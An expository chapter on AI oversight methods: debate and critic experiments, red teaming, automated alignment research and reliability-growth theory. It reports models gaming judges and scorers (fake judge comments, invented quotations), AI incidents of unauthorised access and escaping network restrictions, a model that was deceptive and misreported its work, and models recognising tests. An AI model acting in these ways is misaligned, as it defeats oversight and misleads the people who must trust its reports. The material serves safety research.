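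Debate soon worked better with stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often.

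When the judge cannot read the passage being debated, debaters have an unusually easy way to help, because they can quote from it. One debater quotes a sentence, and the other quotes the sentence that changes its meaning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain comes from finding evidence and not from better checking. They also object to the usual form of consultancy, in which researchers assign the consultant its answer. The consultant must then often defend a wrong answer, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model chose what to argue for.

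### Judges who do not know the subject

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of people judging claims about unfamiliar science and technology. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one is that it dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words.

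The study collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. Each person chose a statement, saw a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the general topic, such as the belief that supersonic airliners had never existed. This let the researchers see whether debate corrected false beliefs or spread them.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right at the end |
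|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Voted in groups after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

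Only the gains from reading a debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. The 92 people who read a debate alone gave 38 right answers before it and 53 afterwards. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is a low score on a question with two options, and the judges still accepted the false statement 42% of the time. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. This group also started unusually low, so guessing again would on average have raised its accuracy towards 50%.

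Abstaining when judges are unsure would improve accuracy somewhat. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who read a debate alone with those who read one before a group discussion, and found that 61.3% were right after the debate. Among judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. But only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so a system that relied on them would leave almost three quarters of the questions undecided and still get a quarter of the rest wrong.

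The voting results reuse these judgments. Carro and colleagues combined them into 72 groups, and with weighted votes the number of groups that reached the right answer rose from 33 to 47 (65.3%). Since the pooled individuals already scored 61.3% after the debate, weighted voting added only about four percentage points. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, as the people who discussed the debate in groups scored 63.0% just before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

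### Models as judges and juries

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models and collected more than 75,000 judgments. The table shows results for models that were not told beforehand what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
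| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

All of these models started out much more accurate than the human judges, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate could therefore give them little new information, but a false argument could still make them switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Gemma, a very small model, ended up slightly below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

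Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a false view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so they acknowledge that the judges may have kept their false views partly because they were following instructions.

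Juries of models did not significantly improve on single judges overall, and seven jurors did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors tended to join the majority, and in juries of identical models, outnumbered jurors gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. But discussion helped seven-member juries drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These jurors were also assigned different personalities, so the gain may not come from using different models.

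### A judge with the same information

A judge that can see everything the debaters see only has to work out what follows from it. In 2024, a team led by Kenton tested such judges on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

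Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help such a judge. In their version, a prover wrote a solution and defended it, and a critic decided whether to agree. The judge saw the whole problem and had to say whether the solution was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the same prover defended the solution it chose without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that software can check.

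The measure, macro-F1, weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
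| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the first three, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. These weaker judges also tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it.

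*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which the critic changed the judge's decision. The task was to build a tree (a branching network) with n points whose branch sizes add up to a required total s. The prover's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the program after trying the sample inputs. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge checked the case of three points and a required total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

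In another case, a program gave a wrong result only when its input was 0, and the critic reported this correctly. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for 0 described a special case that did not exist in the program. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

On the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and did not reject noticeably more of the right ones. Debate therefore reduced soundness error with little loss of completeness. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

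Five pairs are a small sample for inferring a general rule, and the sizes of the gains are uncertain. With a simpler instruction to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better with consultancy. Before relying on debate, a developer can still test on a sample of questions whether the critic outperforms the judge.

### When both debaters are wrong

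An earlier study by two of the same researchers gave nearly the opposite result. *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) compared debate with consultancy under 16 sets of conditions. Debate did worse in 11, equally well in four and better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions usually did at least as well as judges who saw a debate or heard from consultants.

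Debate failed worst in a coding test in which each debater wrote its own solution. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and the judge was GPT-5-nano, which could accept both solutions, one or neither. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% with two consultants and 90% with a debate.

Most of the drop in accuracy occurred when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time with consultancy but only 11% of the time with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right. When each debater defends its own solution, neither argues that both are wrong, whereas in a debate about a single solution, the judge can reject it by siding with the critic.

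The format is probably only part of the explanation, because the earlier study also included debates about a single solution, and these beat consultancy in only one of eight conditions. The earlier study's models were also weaker. In the later study, the judges that benefited were more capable and nearly always checked claims, while the two weaker pairs gained nothing. The later study's main comparisons used one proposed solution at a time, so they do not show whether its stronger judges would also have accepted one of two wrong solutions.

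Carro and colleagues' human judges gained for a different reason, because they lacked facts that the debaters could supply. The judges of code and puzzles already had all the facts and needed to notice an error. A critic's objection helps with that only if the judge can check it and does so.

### Training with debate

Debate began as a training method, but most experiments have used debaters not trained for the task. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were among the first to train debaters. They had a model debate copies of itself on QuALITY questions and trained it to prefer the winning arguments. Judge accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade did not produce a similar gain.

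As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before the researchers trained the consultant to persuade it. They therefore trained the judge on human verdicts, partly so that it would start out treating the consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong.

The debaters in that study argued for assigned answers, so training could improve their arguments but not their choice of answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems as well as argue about the solutions. The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, played both prover and critic and learned from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout training and was not given the right answers. It voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the prover's reward was 0.75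 and the critic's was 0.25.

They compared this with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge sees the solution without a critique. Under the standard method, the prover soon began to exploit the judge, a form of reward hacking. It declared problems flawed and inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In their blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team report that a single model trained directly on a model judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried.

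With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The prover dropped most of these tricks, though it still occasionally declared a problem flawed. The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set also improved slightly:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 274 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 253 |
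| Known right answers | 77.3% | 227 |

Debate therefore removed 21 errors per 1,000, about 45% of the improvement from known answers. More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop ordinary training.

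Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two roles balanced, the team trained the debating model at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only about half of each batch of examples to train it to write solutions. The debate results also combine four training runs with different word limits and instructions, while the comparisons use three runs without a critic and one with known answers.

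### How debaters exploit a judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

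Even within the limits, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training. One version of its instructions told it to confirm right solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, so it learned to do that instead. The same pressure could also favour accuracy. When the researchers told the prover to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, because a model may hold to a habit from earlier training more firmly than to an instruction.

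The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and claimed that the prover had misread the question. Letting the prover reply made the weaker judge more accurate and raised the prover's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply had not helped with the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found for rebuttals. The normal judge had less need of a reply because it could check the critique itself.

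A critic may also recognise an error but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to say whether a solution was right and another to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The first learned reasonably well, while the second improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the second critic to learn from, or may have changed its initial judgement too rarely.

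Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that also used a weak judge and mathematics problems. The prover's accuracy rose there as well, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning.

The prover's accuracy can rise even while the critic deceives the judge, because the prover only needs right solutions to win more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The prover is still rewarded four times as often for a right solution as for a wrong one, so it can learn from these verdicts. But anyone who used this judge to check answers would reject 80% of the right ones, so a judge may be good enough for training and still have very poor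 completeness as a verifier.

Models may also learn to exploit a judge more easily than they learn mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded with known answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its ability to persuade the judge. A trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, but a method for solving one problem may not help with the next.

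### Whether the critic needs training

Training both sides is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, instead generated many samples and chose the ones a judge scored highest, which imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This still took about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of about $500, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

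Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this. Letting the prover reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on proofs written in Lean. The gains on programming and logic were larger than those from letting the prover reason at greater length, so the extra text alone does not explain them.

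Using the critic's most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, though the uncertainty was large enough to hide a small effect. The finding still raises doubts about whether developers need to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where critics that did not learn alongside the prover did not improve on the judge alone.

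The two methods test the critic differently. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that picking the best of several solutions to one question can't teach a model a trick that it then uses on every other question. Training can teach the prover such a trick, and a critic that never changes may keep missing it. The critics in the sampling experiment also had to write without reasoning first, so they often gave the judge reason to distrust them by listing and withdrawing several supposed flaws before reaching a real one.

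## How red teaming finds and patches failures

The methods described so far check an answer that a model has already given, whereas red teaming searches for failures that the developer can then patch. The term comes from American war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security specialists later adopted it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a system. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, red teamers of language models usually learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try one approach after another to make it do that.

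### Benchmarks, audits and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. It lets developers compare models fairly, but it covers only the kinds of question its designers thought to include. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, rank evaluations by the data that testers use. At the lower levels, testers use the training data itself, similar data kept aside for testing, or data from a different period or place. Red teaming belongs to the two highest levels, where testers actively look for cases in which the model fails, either with or without access to its inner workings.

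A red team chooses questions that are likely to make the model fail, so its success rate, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't estimate how often the model fails on a particular mix of questions. If a red team makes a model fail in 30 of 100 attempts, ordinary users won't necessarily see it fail 30% of the time.

An audit checks whether a system or its developer meets certain requirements, often by searching records. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such a search covers only what the models have already done, while a red team creates new situations to see what they would do.

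In practice, "red teaming" overlaps with other terms. Petri's developers call their open-source software an auditing tool, although it does red teaming by simulating adversarial conversations to bring out bad behaviour. CSET notes that many people also use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a model to learn what it can do.

### The cycle

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about contracts to stop inventing details. The work has five steps:

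1. The developer defines the failure, in this case any statement about a contract that the contract does not support.
2. Testers search for inputs that cause it. They might write contracts without a delivery date and ask the model for the date.
3. A person or a program scores each answer. This is easy here, because the testers know that they left the date out.
4. The developer patches the model or the system around it, for example by training the model to answer such questions by saying that the contract gives no date.
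5. The testers try again with new contracts. Some of these should include a delivery date, because otherwise a model that always said "the contract gives no date" would pass.

The developer then repeats the cycle, since the patched model may fail in other ways. Both people and models can search for failures. A lawyer may think of an unusual clause that changes the date under certain conditions. A model can write thousands of contracts overnight, but many of them will test the same weakness.

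In March 2026, Anthropic introduced abstractive red teaming, a method that searches for categories of questions that reliably cause a failure. A category such as "questions about details that the contract leaves out" is more useful than a single question because it helps the developer work out what to fix and how to test the fix.

The same cycle works for harmful outputs and wrong answers, but wrong answers can be harder to recognise. When testers don't know the right answer, comparing two of the model's answers sometimes helps. In a 2024 study summarised by Biecek and Samek, Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. The model gave different diagnoses or treatment suggestions in 37% of the pairs. Such a difference points to a problem when gender and race have no medical relevance, but the comparison doesn't detect an error if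 the model gives both patients the same wrong diagnosis.

Knowing where a model tends to go wrong also makes the search faster. Biecek and Samek cite a study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, added invented sentences to about 1% of transcripts. The problem was worse for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, because the model filled their long pauses with made-up text. A tester who knew this could look for recordings with long pauses instead of picking them at random.

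### What a patch changes

Developers have four main ways to patch a failure, and only one of them changes the model itself:

| Patch | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The model's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody tested | It may cause new failures or weaken other abilities |
| A filter | Which answers or actions get through | It blocks some good ones too |
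| A narrower product | Who can use the model, for which tasks and with which tools | Legitimate users lose some uses |
| No release | Whether the public can use the model at all | Users lose all the benefits of the model |

A filter is a verifier, so it has its own soundness error and completeness. Training has less predictable effects than filtering, since the model may apply what it learns to inputs far from the training examples. This is useful if the model learns to indicate when information is missing, whatever the document, but not if it becomes less likely to answer questions about contracts.

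OpenAI combined several of these patches for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, and limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Only a small group of testers would get those capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

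Holding back a model's release does not prevent failures during its development. All four Claude incidents happened in the kind of tests that Anthropic runs before release. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

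### The case for red teaming

A verifier needs a justification it can assess, while a red team only has to recognise a failure. Suppose testers write a penicillin allergy into a patient's record and the model recommends penicillin. They can see that the answer is wrong without reading the model's reasons, so those reasons don't have to be faithful or even intelligible.

Red teaming also covers a model's actions, not only its claims. A model that uses tools to carry out a long task may cause harm before it gives any answer for a verifier to check. After the Claude incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, so a correct final answer would not excuse the model's actions. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus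 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

A red team also gives the developer transcripts of specific failures. A transcript shows what went wrong, which makes it easier to act on than an error rate of 2%. The developer can turn it into training data and rerun the same test after every later change.

### Early experiments

In 2022, three research groups tested parts of the cycle on models that are now far out of date. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a third model flagged 3.7% of the replies, or more than 18,000, as offensive. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for provoking offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. But most of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", because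 the model kept writing versions of one successful question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic instead paid 324 people to try to get harmful replies from models of different sizes and with different safeguards. The workers made almost 39,000 attempts. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but size made little difference to the others. The hardest systems to attack generated several replies and kept the least harmful ones, though these were often evasive. Reviewers who read the transcripts frequently disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

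Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research studied the patch in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model continued stories, and a filter had to block any continuation in which somebody got injured. The filter was itself a trained model. Contractors searched for injuries that it missed, and the researchers added these to its training data, trained it again and repeated the process. This is adversarial training. Afterwards, the contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure:

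| How the contractors searched | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With a tool that suggested changes in wording | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training did not measurably improve the filter on ordinary stories. The original filter had already reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, close to the limit of what the researchers could measure. Even after adversarial training, a determined person could typically get an injury past the filter in less than an hour.

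### Automated patching

By 2026, models could do much of this work themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that, with little human help, fine-tunes other models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. Three of these lead directly to wrong or overconfident answers: sycophancy, making claims that a given source does not support, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. The rest included deception, social bias and privacy violations.

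Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitor approved the code, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies could read one another's results and knew which benchmarks counted, but they never saw the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

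Each benchmark score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. If a model improves from 60% to 80%, the method closes half the gap and scores 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from the three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a geometric mean of about 0.32. Claude therefore had little to gain from a method that did well on two benchmarks but poorly on the third.

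According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. If a model failed 400 of 1,000 tests, closing 26% of the gap would leave 296 failures and closing 96% would leave 16. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from Claude. The methods they selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always improved behaviour in Petri's simulated conversations.

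Claude also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures they worked on. But the comparison favours Claude. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude's score is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is probably partly due to luck.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. This result is less reliable than the others because Sonnet directly optimised the model's behaviour in Petri, which the main experiments had used as an independent test. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

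### A model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

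These faults may be hard to fix without weakening the model's strengths. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training a model not to give up may also make it less likely to stop and ask for permission.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had also found that the model resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk it out of its restrictions) less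 well, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Weaknesses in how the model reports on its work were part of the reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and the delay did not remove all of them.

### Fixing an example without fixing its cause

If Intel had patched the Pentium by storing the right answer to Coe's division, it would have fixed that one division but left the faulty table in place. Nobody can look up the equivalent of that table in a language model, so a developer who trains on a failure can't see directly whether the training removed the cause or only changed the model's response to similar wording.

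Chen and colleagues found some support for this worry. When Claude optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, but it did when Claude had to improve on several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways. For jailbreaks, for example, the benchmarks covered three kinds of attack.

Developers can guard against narrow patches by training on varied examples and then testing on forms of the failure that they left out of training. But an attacker may think of forms that the developers didn't. Even after several rounds of training, Redwood's contractors kept finding injuries that the filter missed.

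### Testers choose what to look for

A company that organises a red team has to predict what could go wrong. CSET notes that these predictions determine who the testers are and which situations they try. Harms that the organisers or testers overlook can go untested.

The Claude incidents were a failure of this kind. Before them, Anthropic had never tested Claude on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has since added such tests but expects other gaps remain.

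CSET suggests involving more people through public red-teaming exercises and early releases to small groups, which show testers how people use a model. It also recommends testing the whole product, since an app that exchanges data with a search engine, for example, may fail in ways that tests of the model alone do not reveal.

Automation alone does not solve the problem, because Claude had nothing to optimise for until somebody had built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose two ideas for future research. One is to train a model on the failures of earlier generations of models so that it can predict those of the next. The other is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test.

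### Scoring the findings

Red teaming depends on a scorer that can tell failures from acceptable answers. Suppose a search produces 100,000 answers, 100 of which are real failures. A scorer that flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the acceptable answers will flag 90 failures and 999 acceptable answers. People then have to check 1,089 answers to find the 90 failures, and the scorer misses the other 10.

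Scorers can also fail in less predictable ways. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation.

An automated researcher may also exploit the scorer, much as provers learned to exploit judges. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor relied partly on Claude's written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this may work less well with future models.

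Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also worry about honest mistakes. They argue that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor models detect, leading developers to wrongly believe a model is safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing failures that existing tests can measure, but acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is harder to judge.

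A red team's scorer has advantages over a verifier that must approve answers while users wait. The scorer can spend hours on an answer, run a program in a safe copy of the system or consult an expert, and it can use facts that the testers planted, such as the missing delivery date. These advantages matter less for questions that nobody can answer reliably. For those questions, the team could use a critic or a debate to help score the findings, but the scores would be only as reliable as that method.

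### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, tested GPT-6 Astra with lengthy reasoning and found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model recognised it was being tested, according to Forkast. OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted by thezvi.

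A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which could make the measured failure rate much too low. Suppose a model recognises 41% of its tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a failure rate of about 3%, while users will see 5%. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero.

A model can also behave worse in a test than it would on real systems. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the Claude incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they might have behaved better on real systems. But Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so such a statement is not good evidence that a model would stop if the targets were real.

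Anthropic therefore tested how much the belief mattered. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript of its incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had correctly recognised its target as a real company, became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Such comparisons can show what a model responds to even if no single test looks completely real.

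Training on tests could teach a model to recognise them. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. Developers can also search records of ordinary use for failures. This avoids the risk that the model recognises an artificial test, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

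## Whether finding and patching can reach zero error

A developer who keeps searching for failures and patching them may hope to end up with a model that never gives a wrong answer. This hope rests on five premises:

1. The model has a finite number of faults.
2. The search eventually finds every one of them.
3. Each patch removes the fault it targets.
4. Patches do not create new faults.
5. Testers ask the same kinds of question as users do, in the same proportions.

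A "fault" here is a cause of wrong answers, like the missing entries in the Pentium's lookup table. It may affect a single question or millions. If all five premises hold, the error rate tends to zero as testing goes on. Researchers have studied this process in ordinary software since the early 1970s as "reliability growth". Their results show how much testing this process requires even when every patch works.

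### How fast the error rate can fall

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on the errors that remain after a given amount of testing. Take a fault that causes a wrong answer to a fraction λ of questions. The probability that it causes no failure in t random tests is about e^(−λt), where e is roughly 2.718. In that case it remains and adds λ to the error rate. Otherwise the developer removes it, so its expected contribution to the error rate is about λe^(−λt).

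Common faults contribute little because they rarely survive, and very rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever cause an error. The worst faults are in between, as the figures for a million tests show:

| The fault causes one error in | Chance that it survives a million tests | Expected errors per billion answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 answers | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million answers | 37% | 368 |
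| 10 million answers | 90% | 90 |
| 1 billion answers | 99.9% | 1 |

A fault's contribution is greatest when λ is 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), so N faults leave an expected error rate of at most N/(e·t). With 1,000 faults and 1,000,000 tests, the limit is about 0.00037, or 370 wrong answers in a million. Ten million tests lower it to 37 in a million and a hundred million to about 4, but no amount of testing brings it to zero. The developer may have removed the last fault, but could not tell this from the test results.

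The model reaches this limit only if each of its 1,000 faults causes one error in a million answers. Its error rate would then have been 0.1% before testing, and a million tests would have removed only 63% of the errors. Real faults differ widely in how often they cause errors. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the limit is about four times too high if the faults' error rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. They later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

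The theory agreed fairly well with records from real software. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults in total, most intervals between failures were longer than the predicted minimum average. One was far shorter, because an attempted fix had introduced a new fault.

### Faults that almost never show

Testing usually finds common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

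They also cite data that Adams published in 1984 on some large systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running time. In a system with 1,000 faults, this third would together cause one error every 15 years, or about 67 a year across 1,000 installations. But removing any one of these faults would make no noticeable difference.

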